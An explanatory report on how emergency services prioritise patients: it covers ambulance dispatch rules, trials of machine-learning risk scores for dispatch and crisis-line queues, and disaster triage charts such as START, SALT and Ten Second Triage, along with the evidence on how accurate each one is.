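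| Quiet zone's | 8 min | 8 min | 8 min |

Sending the farther ambulance makes the first caller wait two minutes longer but saves the second caller nine minutes on average. Even if the second call might not come, this choice shortens the total expected wait as long as the chance of that call is above two in nine, or about 22%.

The calculation's weakness is that it counts every minute as equal. If the first caller's husband is in cardiac arrest, two minutes may matter more to him than nine minutes would to a person with a broken ankle. The gain is also uneven, because a second caller in the quiet zone would wait 20 minutes instead of 5. People there have some reason to object to a policy that regularly sends their ambulance elsewhere.

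*Multi-criteria assignment problems for optimising the emergency medical services (EMS)* reports that the closest-ambulance rule was first proved not to be optimal in 1972. *An Analytical Approach for Dispatch Operations of Emergency Medical Services* summarises a later study by Jagtenberg and colleagues, which compared two ways of dispatching in a realistic model of a Dutch ambulance service. In one, the dispatcher learned of each call as it came in and sent the nearest idle ambulance. In the other, a program was given every call in advance and worked out the best possible assignments. The nearest-ambulance rule led to about 2.7 times as many late arrivals as the best possible assignments.

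That figure is an upper limit on the possible improvement, and a better rule would close only part of the gap. Some of the extra late arrivals would occur under any rule because no dispatcher knows where the next emergency will be.

A more usable answer is to relax the nearest-ambulance rule only for patients who can wait longer. *Two-Tiered Ambulance Dispatch and Redeployment considering Patient Severity Classification Errors* simulated a service with basic and advanced ambulances, allowing for mistakes in judging how ill patients were. A policy that took later calls into account did better than a "greedy" one, which did not. The better policy still sent the nearest suitable unit to almost every patient classed as high-risk, with exceptions rising only from 5% to 9% as advanced ambulances became more plentiful. Distance had less influence on the choice for low-risk patients. In the two-zone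 town, that would mean sending the nearest ambulance to the cardiac arrest and the farther one to the ankle injury.

### Vehicles held back for future calls

A dispatcher can even hold back the last free ambulance for a time, in case a more serious call comes in. This extends the principle of saving the most lives to people who have not called yet.

In an example with invented numbers, a service has one free ambulance, and sending it to a Category 4 patient would occupy it for an hour. There is a 10% chance of a Category 1 call nearby during that hour, and the longer journey from the next station would lower that patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. Sending the ambulance now would therefore lose an expected 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 lives. If waiting an hour would lower the Category 4 patient's chance of survival by less than 2 percentage points, the service saves more lives on average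 by holding the ambulance back.

The policy is hard to explain to a family because it makes a real patient wait to help another who may not exist. It also depends on an accurate estimate of whether the first patient can wait.

Services have gentler ways to keep a reserve. Some move free ambulances to temporary posts so that each area has cover for the next call. *Dynamic ambulance relocation* contrasts this with sending every vehicle back to a fixed station after each job. Moving a vehicle between calls doesn't make any patient wait, and it reduces the harm done by the nearest-vehicle rule. If the quiet zone's ambulance moved into the busy zone as soon as the first crew left, most second callers would have help nearby. English services can also use taxis, volunteer drivers or patient transport vehicles for less serious cases, which keeps emergency ambulances free for the sickest patients.

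### How often is the code wrong?

All of these choices depend on the code assigned after the first few minutes of questions. Wang and colleagues checked such codes in Singapore, where the national service has 84 ambulances for more than 190,000 calls a year and gives call-takers one minute to assess a case. They compared the call-taker's priority level with the one paramedics chose after examining the patient in 361,506 cases from January 2018 to August 2020. They reduced the levels to three: critical, emergency and non-emergency.

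The call-takers agreed with the paramedics in 47.6% of cases. They over-triaged 45.7% and under-triaged 6.7%, which is close to the 50% and 5% that some planners consider acceptable. The Singapore protocols favor over-triage by design, since any report of chest pain, abnormal breathing, reduced consciousness or profuse bleeding automatically put a patient at the highest level.

Poor information explains some of the rest. Paramedics judged 54,134 patients critical, but call-takers had recorded about half of them as breathing normally. Call-takers recorded 4,681 patients as not breathing, and paramedics judged nearly a third of them not to be critical. A frightened relative may misread what they see. The patient's condition may also change before the crew arrives, so some of the apparent errors may have been correct when the call-taker made the decision.

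Call-takers gave the critical code 1.8 times as often to critical patients as to others. Since only 15% of patients were critical, only about a quarter of those given the code were critical. This is a serious problem for a service that uses first-come order within each category, because when several patients with the critical code are waiting, the one who called first will often be someone who could have waited.

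The Singapore rates may not hold in England, because Singapore used its own protocols, which resemble Criteria-Based Dispatch more than MPDS. But Wang and colleagues cite other studies that raise concerns about the accuracy of priority dispatch systems. One English rule also encourages over-triage. After a serious incident or a coroner's ruling, a trust may respond to a type of call at a higher category than its national code, but never at a lower one. A death from under-triage can therefore change how a trust responds to later calls, but the rule provides no similar way to respond to the less visible harm that over-triage does to other callers.

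Better use of the same answers might help. Wang and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on the call records, and it lowered over-triage to 31.1% on cases not used in training. Its under-triage rate was 8.1%, about a fifth higher than the call-takers', though they describe the two rates as similar. Per 100,000 calls, the model would give about 14,600 fewer patients too high a priority and about 1,400 more patients too low a priority. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how short of ambulances the service is and on what happens to those 1,400 patients.

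### AI on emergency and non-emergency lines

With both MPDS and NHS Pathways, a person talks to the caller. So far, AI systems that talk to callers themselves have mostly not handled new emergencies. The one in Lake County answers non-emergency calls, and the one on the New Orleans emergency line takes only calls about crashes the centre already knows about.

England's official plans make a similar distinction. The *Medium Term Planning Framework* tells the health service to start moving, from April 2026, to "AI-assisted triage" that guides patients to self-care or the right service. Patients will reach it mainly through the NHS App, but also by telephone or in person. For 999 calls, the 2026/27 specification requires "an appropriately trained person" to carry out the triage in full using an accredited tool, so an AI system could support that person but not replace them.

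The boundary between the app and 999 depends on patients choosing the right service. Someone with chest pain who thinks it is indigestion may open the app instead of dialling 999. If the app's result is also indigestion, they never enter the ambulance queue, and none of the safeguards for 999 callers apply.

Research systems automate more than the services do. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, as the dispatcher. At each turn in the conversation, the program picks one of 32 types of complaint, looks up the instructions for it and uses them to decide what to ask or advise. A second language model plays the caller, who may be the patient, a relative, a bystander or someone who speaks little English. Four physicians rated 100 simulated calls. The dispatcher contacted the correct other services, such as police or fire, in 94%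 of cases and gave advice in 91%.

Neither figure is an under-triage rate. The simulated callers may also have been easier to deal with than real ones, because the researchers built them from hospital records and matched their speech to only five real 911 transcripts. Li and colleagues propose using the system to train dispatchers and test protocols, and see it as a basis for advising dispatchers during live calls. Before it could take the call from the woman whose husband has chest pain, someone would need to compare the priorities it assigns with what crews find when they arrive, as Wang and colleagues did for Singapore's call-takers.

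## Do learned risk scores pick the right patient from the queue?

When a service puts half its calls into one category, it usually helps those patients in the order they called, although some are much sicker than others. A learned risk score might separate them better, because it can use everything the call-taker recorded instead of only the finding that determined their category. Few researchers have tested this on live calls. When Spangler and colleagues published their Swedish trial, MADLAD, in March 2026, recent reviews had found only one earlier randomised trial of such a tool in ambulance care.

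### The MADLAD trial

The trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024 at two dispatch centres, in Uppsala and Västmanland, where nurses answer the calls. It included only adults whom a nurse had given a low priority, meaning an ambulance without lights and sirens. Excluding high-priority patients limited the harm a bad score could do. Low-priority patients also do most of the queueing, because the centres usually keep one ambulance in reserve for the next high-priority call.

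When an ambulance became free and several of these patients were waiting, the dispatcher selected them on the screen and pressed a button. The software randomly assigned the situation to one of two groups. In the control group, it calculated the risk scores but hid them. In the other group, it marked the patient with the highest score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange otherwise. In both groups, the dispatcher conferred with the nurses before choosing. Dispatchers left out situations in which another factor would determine the choice, such as distance, a patient lying outdoors in the cold, or calls more than 30 minutes apart.

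The model used up to 2,367 pieces of information about each call, mostly answers to the nurses' scripted questions and words or word pairs from their notes. It used these to estimate the probabilities of four outcomes, which it combined into one score.

| Predicted outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Crew finds abnormal airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness | 4 |
| Crew drives to hospital with lights and sirens | 2 |
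| Crew gives treatment, such as drugs or oxygen, or alerts the hospital in advance | 1 |
| Patient enters hospital within 72 hours or dies within 30 days | 1 |

All four are proxy outcomes, measurable stand-ins for the need for an ambulance. Hospital admission is a poor proxy. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019) examined the records of 38,203 ambulance patients in Uppsala. Hospitals admitted about half of the patients at every priority level, from suspected cardiac arrests down to calls that could wait, but the share who needed intensive care fell from 10.0% at the top level to 1.6% at the bottom. A model trained only on admissions would learn to predict who needs a hospital bed, which is of little use for deciding who needs an ambulance in the next half hour. Combining several proxies helps if their faults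 differ, since one hospital's admission habits do not affect what an ambulance crew finds at the patient's home.

Spangler and colleagues judged the dispatchers' choices against the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which hospitals and ambulance crews use to spot patients at risk of getting worse. It covers breathing rate, oxygen level, pulse, systolic blood pressure, temperature, consciousness and whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen. Each abnormal finding adds 1 to 3 points, for a maximum of 20. In the Uppsala records from 2016 to 2018, the average score was 5.8 at the highest priority level and 2.4 at the lowest.

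A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose first measurements, taken by a crew or hospital, gave the highest NEWS. Ties also counted as correct, so random choices would have been right more than half the time. The trial analysed 1,245 situations involving 2,764 patients.

| How the first patient was chosen | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random (estimate) | 55.7% |
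| Dispatcher and nurses, no score | 62.5% |
| Dispatcher and nurses, with the score | 68.3% |
| Always the marked patient (estimate) | 72.2% |

Experienced staff beat chance by about 7 percentage points without the score and by almost 13 with it, a gain of about one correct choice in every 17 situations. They also decided faster with the score, taking a median of 96 seconds to send the ambulance instead of 202, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Even with the score, staff left a sicker patient waiting in almost a third of situations.

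### How firm is the result?

The p-value was 0.047. If the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 47 of 1,000 trials, just under the conventional limit of 50. Some patients were missing vital signs, so the researchers filled in plausible values generated partly at random. Changing the random starting number could push the p-value over the limit. Spangler and colleagues report this and ask readers not to treat the p-value as a pass or a fail.

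The trial was underpowered because the researchers stopped before reaching the planned 1,500 situations. They stopped early because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis, which is less concerning than stopping because the results looked good. They also lost 250 situations in which a patient declined to take part after learning of the study by post.

Some dispatchers may have tried to get round the randomisation to see the risk score, which would suggest that they thought it useful. In 350 cases, a dispatcher ran a comparison and then ran another that included the same patients before sending anyone an ambulance. Of these, 200 had started in the control group, compared with the 175 expected from an even split. The software assigned exact repeats to the same group, but dispatchers could avoid this by adding another patient. The final groups had 660 situations with the score and 585 without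 it. The researchers excluded the suspect comparisons, and the patients in the two groups were similar in age and sex, so any bias is probably small.

A more basic doubt is whether NEWS was the right yardstick, because it measures severity from vital signs, which can be nearly normal in the early stages of a heart attack. NEWS was also not fully independent of the risk score, because the researchers had chosen the 4:2:1:1 weights to make the score behave like NEWS on past data. Compared with dispatchers, the model favoured elderly patients with general complaints and patients with breathing trouble or fever, both of which raise NEWS directly. The gain was about the same when the researchers used the four actual outcomes as the yardstick (from 63.0% to 69.6% at the Uppsala site), but the model had learned to predict those outcomes. The trial did not test whether the score saved lives or prevented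 anyone from getting worse.

### When staff overrule the score

Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the marked patient in 80.9% of situations. In the control group, where the score was hidden, they chose the patient it would have marked in 54.0%. Always following the score would have raised the share of correct choices from 68.3% to an estimated 72.2%. All of that gain comes from the 19% of situations in which dispatchers overruled the score, so the marked patient would have been the correct choice there about 20 percentage points more often than the patient they picked. Some of those decisions may still have been sensible, since a dispatcher might give priority to someone in severe pain, which NEWS does not measure.

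The red and orange markings should have helped dispatchers decide when to trust the model, but dispatchers followed it in 81.7% of high-confidence situations and 80.3% of low-confidence ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet the colours were informative, since the marked patient had the highest NEWS in 78.5% of high-confidence situations but only 67.4% of low-confidence ones. Spangler and colleagues estimate that following every red marking and leaving the orange cases, about half of all decisions, to the dispatchers would have been correct 71.8% of the time, almost as often as following the score every time.

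The earlier randomised trial had a bigger problem with compliance. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a model that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen and re-estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the system showed the dispatcher an alert, but hid it for calls in the control group. Speed matters because a dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions.

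On average, the model raised its alert about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest. Among 654 confirmed arrests, dispatchers who could see the alert recognised 93.1%, compared with 90.5% for those who could not, a difference that could be due to chance. Recognition took 1.7 minutes in both groups.

The trial's design partly explains the result. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for an improvement of 10 percentage points, but they counted only arrests that the model had detected. Dispatchers in the control group already recognised 90.5% of these, so even if dispatchers had followed the model every time, the gain would have been only 9.5 points. The result therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

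False alarms are another likely reason. More than four in five alerts concerned someone who was not in cardiac arrest, so dispatchers were usually right to hesitate. Over all the calls the model processed, acting on every alert would have caught 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on emergency runs, about 28 for each extra arrest. That may be acceptable in a quiet hour, but not when other patients with life-threatening conditions are waiting for the same ambulances. Blomberg and colleagues recommend both more training for dispatchers and a model that raises fewer false alarms.

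The model also processed only about three-quarters of the 226,130 calls during the trial, because the servers were too small for the load. The failures affected cardiac arrests and other calls equally and did not bias the comparison. But a service that relied on the alerts would have been without them for about one call in four.

A risk score had even less effect on decisions in a Dutch hospital trial. The trial's protocol, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*, describes a model that uses age, sex and blood tests to estimate a patient's risk of dying within 31 days. The researchers planned to count how often seeing that estimate changed the doctor's treatment plan. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that it changed the plan for 1 of 644 patients, although the model ranked patients by risk better than the doctors' intuition did.

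But software can change what staff do. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, revealed that the city's fire department had been using such software without the public's knowledge. It listens to medical calls and prompts dispatchers to refer some callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance, and the department's medical director credits it with an increase in those referrals, according to GeekWire. In a hospital study by Taylor and colleagues, summarised in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng, 2026), triage nurses with an AI tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the emergency department faster.

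Timing may explain some of these differences. The Swedish dispatchers asked for the score when they had to choose between patients. The Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation, and the Dutch doctors saw their score only after they had examined the patient and made a plan. The trials differ in too many other ways to confirm that timing mattered, but a designer could easily test this by showing the same score at different moments.

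### Predicted risk is not predicted benefit

Better compliance helps only if the patient with the highest score is the one who should go first. In an invented example, two patients are waiting for the same ambulance. One is a man with end-stage heart failure and no treatments left. His chance of dying within a month is 40% whether the crew arrives now or in 45 minutes. The other is a woman with a slow internal bleed, whose chance of dying is 2% if the crew arrives now and 6% if it arrives in 45 minutes.

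A perfectly accurate risk score would put the man first, and the expected number of deaths would be 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46. Putting the woman first would lower it to 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42. He may still need a crew to relieve his breathlessness, but if the aim is to save lives, patients should be ranked by savability, and his is zero. The Swedish score would probably also wrongly put him first, because a crew would find his breathing abnormal and give him oxygen, and both raise the score.

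A risk score can also rank a patient too low, which is harder to notice. Models learn from patients who received care, so a condition that crews treat very well looks harmless in the records. Someone with a severe allergic reaction may need adrenaline within minutes and be home the same evening. A model trained only to predict deaths would rate such patients as low risk, even though their risk is low because an ambulance came quickly. The Swedish score partly corrects for this by including the crew's findings and treatments.

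A recent Chinese model shows how a proxy can favour patients whom an ambulance may not be able to help. *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (2026) used call-takers' notes from Nanning to predict a "critical outcome", which includes dying at the scene and remaining unstable despite initial treatment. A dispatcher who ranked callers by this score would move some people up the queue because treatment was likely to fail. Some of them might still gain from reaching hospital sooner, but the score does not identify which ones. The proxy was also unstable over time. Critical outcomes made up 35.3% of cases in 2021–2024 but 24.2% in 2025, although the patients' ages and main complaints hardly changed.

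Still, identifying high-risk patients can save lives when doctors can help them. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a randomised trial of 15,965 hospital patients in which software warned doctors about those whose heart tracings suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of the control group, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The reduction was mainly among the high-risk patients. But those doctors did not have to choose between patients. They could examine a flagged patient more closely and stop there if nothing could be done, whereas a dispatcher who sends the only free ambulance to one patient makes another wait.

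To predict benefit directly, a model would have to learn how similar patients fared after different waits. Ordinary dispatch records are misleading because the sickest patients tend to get help fastest, which can make short waits appear to cause deaths. A dispatch system could avoid this problem by drawing lots when two patients seem equally urgent. Neither patient could reasonably complain, and over several years, comparing their outcomes would show which kinds of patient are harmed by waiting.

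### Crisis Text Line's queue

Crisis Text Line, a US charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, relies more on a model to order its queue than the ambulance services do. Bob Filbin, the charity's chief data scientist, told Caring Magazine that crisis lines have traditionally answered people in order of arrival. This can leave someone who is about to attempt suicide waiting behind people with less urgent problems, especially late at night, when the line is busiest.

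When Crisis Text Line started in 2013, counsellors read through the waiting messages and picked the person who seemed most in need instead of keeping strictly to first-come order, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using data to help people in distress get help faster*. This was slow. The charity's first automatic system, which its own *Embracing AI to Save Lives* also dates to 2013, was a list of about 50 words, including "die" and "suicide". Anyone who used one of them in their opening messages went to the top of the queue. The list gave a false alarm for "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" and missed "I am walking towards the bridge".

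The charity replaced the list with a model that learned from past conversations. The model scored each word or phrase by its pointwise mutual information with high risk, which is the logarithm of how many times more often the two occur together than they would if they were unrelated. If 2% of all conversations are high-risk, but 20% of those containing a certain phrase are, the ratio is 10 and the phrase scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3. A phrase unrelated to risk scores 0.

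On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model gave 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and had a 13% lower miss rate. The 13% is relative, so if the list had missed 30 of every 100 people at imminent risk, the model would still have missed about 26. The charity also reports an overall accuracy of 90.2%, which is hard to interpret without knowing what share of texters were at imminent risk. If one in ten were, a program that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate.

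Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that a later version, built from neural networks, identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, and that the charity could answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. One night in December 2017, when a viral post had brought a record number of texters, the system moved someone who had just taken an overdose to the top of the queue. A counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the person within an hour.

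Ranking by risk is easier to defend here than in the heart-failure example. The charity defines imminent risk as a wish to die together with a plan, the means to carry it out and a time frame of 24 hours or less. That definition includes urgency, and counsellors may be able to talk the person out of the plan or send emergency help. But the later model was trained on a looser label, a "Suicide" tag that counsellors added after the conversation, which could include people in no immediate danger. People who gave up before a counsellor answered presumably never received a tag, so the model could not learn from them.

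Almost all the evidence for the new queue comes from the charity, and none of it is from a randomised trial. The figures show that the model finds many high-risk texters and that they get quick replies, but not how many suicides this prevents or how much longer a low-ranked texter waits on a crowded night. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that waits became shorter for other texters too. That is plausible if counsellors no longer had to read the whole queue before choosing, and it would mean that automating the choice helped even some of the people the model ranked lower.

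## How do triage rules sort the injured at a disaster?

Responders at a train crash or a bombing have to sort people before anyone knows how many are hurt, usually without a computer. They follow a flowchart short enough to memorise. According to *Triage in major incidents*, experts based most of these charts on their own opinions, often with little evidence.

### START and its four colours

Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment (START) is the most widely used of these charts in North America, according to *Effectiveness of and Adherence to Triage Algorithms During Prehospital Response* (Kamler, Taube and colleagues, 2023). A fire department and a hospital in Newport Beach, California, developed it in 1983. A responder should spend less than a minute on each casualty. The version in Family Practice Notebook, a medical reference site, has four steps, and the responder stops at the first one that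 determines the colour.

1. Walking: anyone who can walk is green.
2. Breathing: if a casualty is not breathing, the responder opens the airway. A casualty who then starts breathing is red, and one who does not is black. Anyone breathing more than 30 times a minute is also red.
3. Circulation: a casualty with no pulse at the wrist is red, and the responder controls any bleeding. (The original test was how fast colour returned to a pressed fingertip, which is less reliable in the cold.)
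4. Mental state: a casualty who cannot follow a simple command is red, and one who can is yellow.

*Ten Second Triage (TST)* (2023), from the National Ambulance Resilience Unit, includes a training case of a man sitting against a wall with several stab wounds in his back. He can talk and is not bleeding heavily. Suppose he also breathes 24 times a minute, has a pulse at the wrist and squeezes a responder's hand when asked. He cannot walk, which rules out a green tag, but he passes the other three tests and gets a yellow one. If he is bleeding inside his chest, the pulse at his wrist may disappear 20 minutes later. A second check would then change his tag to red, but only after a 20-minute delay.

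Each colour rests on a different principle. The meanings in the table come from CHEMM's *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, a US health department page.

| Colour | Meaning | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Green, minor | Unlikely to get worse over days | Low severity |
| Yellow, delayed | Serious, but unlikely to get much worse for several hours | High severity, low urgency |
| Red, immediate | Needs care within minutes (up to 60) and can benefit from it | Urgency and savability |
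| Black, expectant | Unlikely to survive with the care available | Low savability |

The definition of the black category refers to the care available, but none of the four steps has the responder count ambulances or surgeons. The responder's only test of whether someone can be saved is to open the airway and see if breathing starts. A woman who is still breathing despite a hopeless head injury is therefore tagged red, whether the crash has injured three people or 300.

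START also doesn't rank patients within a colour. According to *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008), a review by a US expert committee, neither do most such systems, although some patients in each group clearly need treatment sooner than others. If 12 casualties are red and four ambulances are waiting, the crews have to choose whom to take. They might take the nearest patients or those tagged first, which would bring back first-come order among the people for whom waiting is most dangerous. The Sacco method is an exception, because it uses software to give each patient a numerical priority.

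### SALT and the expectant category

The same committee compared nine existing systems and found none well enough tested to recommend nationally. It combined parts of them into a new one, SALT, which stands for sort, assess, life-saving interventions, and treatment or transport.

A responder using SALT starts by calling out to everyone at once. People who can walk go to a set place, and the responder assesses them last. People who can wave or move with purpose come second. Those who lie still or have an obvious threat to life, such as heavy bleeding, come first. Walking affects only the order of assessment, because someone who can walk may still have a serious injury. (START makes all walkers green.)

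Before choosing a colour, the responder gives any quick treatment that could save the casualty's life, such as stopping heavy bleeding, opening the airway, releasing trapped air from the chest or injecting an antidote. The responder then checks whether the casualty follows commands, has a pulse, breathes without distress and is no longer bleeding heavily. Casualties who pass all four checks are green if their injuries are minor and yellow if they are not. The man with the stab wounds would again be yellow.

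The flowchart in the University of Rochester Medical Center's *SALT Triage Handout* has one more question for a casualty who is breathing but fails any of the checks: "Likely to survive given current resources?" The casualty is red if the answer is yes, and expectant, with a grey tag, if it is no.

This question is a rough test of savability, because most people who reach it would probably die without treatment.

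A casualty's category also depends on the size of the disaster relative to the help available. The woman with the head injury might be red when 16 ambulances have come for 30 casualties and grey when only four have. Frykberg (2002) accepts in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings* that, in such a shortage, some people whom doctors might have saved will go untreated. His examples of expectant injuries include severe head injuries, cardiac arrest, and extensive deep burns.

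The committee knew that first responders would find this judgement hard, so it allows them to leave out the grey category and tag such patients red until someone more experienced arrives. It also wants staff to recheck grey patients often as help arrives, and chose a separate colour partly to make these patients easy to find. Rechecking matters because a wrong grey tag is hard to detect later. An untreated patient will probably die, and the death will seem to confirm the tag.

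### Ten Second Triage

In April 2023, the UK introduced Ten Second Triage, a faster chart for any emergency worker, including police officers and firefighters. It leaves out pulse and breathing counts.

The responder first checks whether the casualty can walk. Anyone who can is green. If the casualty can't walk, the responder checks for severe bleeding. A casualty who is bleeding severely is red, and the responder treats the bleeding with pressure, packing or a tourniquet. If there is no severe bleeding, the responder checks whether the casualty is talking. A casualty who is talking is red if a search finds a penetrating wound anywhere from the neck to the buttocks, and yellow otherwise. If the casualty is not talking, the responder opens the airway and checks for breathing. A casualty who is breathing is red, and one who is not gets a silver tag marked "Not Breathing". Children under two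 are always red because their injuries are hard to judge.

The man with the stab wounds is therefore red at once. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* (Park, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the 2015 Paris attacks, which found that responders tended to under-triage people with such wounds and over-triage people whose bleeding they could stop by pressing on the wound. Ten Second Triage corrects the first error but may repeat the second. Under SALT, a casualty can be yellow once a tourniquet has stopped the bleeding, but under Ten Second Triage anyone who needed a tourniquet is red. Anyone with a penetrating wound to the torso is also red, however shallow the wound, while a crash victim who is bleeding internally but still talking normally will be yellow.

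The silver tag replaces the "dead" category of older charts. Families at recent inquests had objected that responders gave up on people too quickly, and the National Ambulance Resilience Unit accepts that ten seconds is too short to tell a fatal wound from a condition that resuscitation might reverse, such as a heart attack. Responders put a silver-tagged casualty in the recovery position and move on unless they have people to spare for resuscitation. Who gets attention first still depends on who can be saved, but a clinician decides later whether a silver-tagged casualty becomes red or is dead.

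Speed matters because people with severe bleeding or a blocked airway may die within minutes, before a responder using a slower tool reaches them. Park and colleagues compared two triage tools in a mock attack with 37 casualties, played by actors and mannequins. A team of ten responders and a leader took 1,500 seconds to sort everyone with the NHS's Major Incident Triage Tool, which includes breathing and heart rates. Five teams of the same size took 300 to 480 seconds with Ten Second Triage. The last casualty who needed life-saving treatment got it after 1,377 seconds with the slower tool and after 185 to 416 seconds with the faster one.

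A team using the faster tool triaged one casualty about every ten seconds on average. With ten people working at once, each casualty took more than 100 seconds of one responder's time, including treatment and walking between casualties.

Only one team used the slower tool alone, and it went first, before anyone knew the scene. But practice cannot explain the whole difference, because the next team was also new to the scene and finished in 360 seconds with Ten Second Triage.

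Accuracy was almost the same, at 80.3% for Ten Second Triage and 79.3% for the slower tool. However, the researchers appear to have used a separate answer key for each tool, so these figures mainly show how well people followed each tool's chart, not which tool is better for finding the people who most need help. Teams using the same tool on the same casualties scored from 70% to 89%. After the first sorting, ambulance staff can re-triage everyone with the slower tool at a safer place.

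### How many of the right people do they find?

The usual measure is sensitivity, the share of people who truly needed urgent care whom the rule marked as urgent. START's results vary enormously.

| Patients | What START had to identify | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,144 trauma patients, from records | Critical injury | 85% |
| 335 adults | Need for life-saving treatment | 52% |
| Civilian trauma registry | Need for life-saving treatment | 29% |
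| 100 injured patients | Red category | 14% |

The first result comes from *Mass Casualty Triage*, the next two from the review by Kamler and colleagues, and the last from *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*. The results vary partly because accuracy was judged by different standards. START does worse when judged by who needs treatment, because someone like the man with the stab wounds may need an operation to survive while his pulse and breathing still look acceptable.

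Another tool in the registry study, the Modified Physiological Triage Tool, found 58% of the patients who needed life-saving treatment, twice as many as START. But 67% of those it marked as urgent did not need such treatment, compared with 45% for START. A separate comparison used the records of 195,709 patients to test how well the rules predicted death. The review *Management of mass casualty incidents* reports that, among patients aged 16 to 64, START had an 80% chance of ranking a patient who died above one who survived. The Modified Physiological Triage Tool had a 46% chance, slightly worse than guessing. As with the hospital risk scores, predicting who will die is a different task from finding the people whom fast treatment could help. A planner who judged the two tools by how well they predict death would choose START, but one who judged them by how well they find patients who need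 life-saving treatment might well choose the Modified Physiological Triage Tool.

Kamler and colleagues cite a study in which researchers applied both SALT and START to the same 125 adults in an emergency department. SALT put only 52% of them in the right category, but that was better than START's 36%. START under-triaged 57% of the patients and over-triaged 7%, while SALT under-triaged 26% and over-triaged 22%.

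None of these patients came from a mass-casualty event. Studies with written cases resemble one even less, and they tend to make triage rules look better than they are. In *The implication of a translational triage tool in mass casualty incidents*, 164 participants sorted five patient cards, and START reached a sensitivity of 92%.

### Exercises and real disasters

Researchers have rarely been able to check a triage chart against what happened to the victims of a real disaster. One exception is a 2002 train crash in California where crews used START. *Mass Casualty Triage* reports that they gave 64 of 132 patients (48%) the right category, over-triaged 65 and under-triaged three. They correctly categorized every patient who should have been red, but *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* gives a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 100% for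 this result, which is what one would get from just two such patients. The crash therefore provides a good deal of evidence about over-triage but almost none about whether START identifies the people who are dying.

In many disasters, responders do not use the charts. Kamler and colleagues cite a survey in which 68.7% of respondents reported doing full triage in drills, but only 16.3% in real incidents. The most common reason for not using tags was that a hospital was close by. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, responders used few tags on the roughly 250 casualties. They moved people to a collection point, did a quick sweep, gave life-saving treatment and loaded ambulances. All the critical patients had left within an hour. This shows that formal tags are not always necessary, but Boston had an unusual amount of help available, so the same approach might fail elsewhere.

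Soldiers have come to a similar view. Rush, Lauria and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Triage in Military Mass Casualty Response*, surveyed medics about 29 military events and found that the medics seldom used formal systems with flowcharts and coloured tags. *Triage in Action* (2025) supports a US military committee's proposal to replace such systems with a simpler two-pass method.

### Does over-triage kill people?

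Frykberg, a trauma surgeon, argued that over-triage, which planners usually tolerate, is dangerous after a bombing because people with minor injuries fill the hospital and delay care for the few who are dying. He compared ten bombings, or groups of bombings, from 1969 to 1995, and calculated the over-triage rate as the share of people sent for immediate care who were not critically injured. The table shows six of the ten.

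| Bombing | Critically injured survivors | Over-triage | Deaths among the critically injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guildford, 1974 | 22 | 8% | 0 |
| Craigavon, 1970s | 113 | 20% | 5 (4%) |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 52 | 37% | 5 (10%) |
| Bologna, 1980 | 48 | 73.5% | 11 (23%) |
| Old Bailey, London, 1973 | 4 | 79% | 1 (25%) |
| Beirut, 1983 | 19 | 80% | 7 (37%) |

Across all ten, the correlation between over-triage and the death rate was 0.92, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. Frykberg concluded that over-triage can lead to deaths.

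Some of these points rest on very small numbers. At the Old Bailey, one more death would have doubled the rate to 50%. The bombings also differed in other ways. In Beirut, survivors had to travel to hospitals in other countries, and six of the seven who later died had waited more than six hours for rescue and treatment. Frykberg says that triage accuracy mattered less in Beirut and at Cu Chi in Vietnam because both places were isolated. Without those two, the correlation is still about 0.90, so they do not explain the pattern on their own.

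Part of the correlation between over-triage and the death rate among the critically injured may be arithmetic, since both rates depend on how many survivors are counted as critical. In the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, 9 survivors were critically injured, 2 of whom died, and 12 others were sent for immediate care. The over-triage rate was therefore 57% (12 of 21) and the death rate 22% (2 of 9). If doctors had counted 6 of those 12 as critical, the rates would have been 29% and 13%, with no change in anyone's care. The share of survivors counted as critical ranged from 2.5% at the Old Bailey to 34% at Guildford, so differences in classification could produce some of the correlation.

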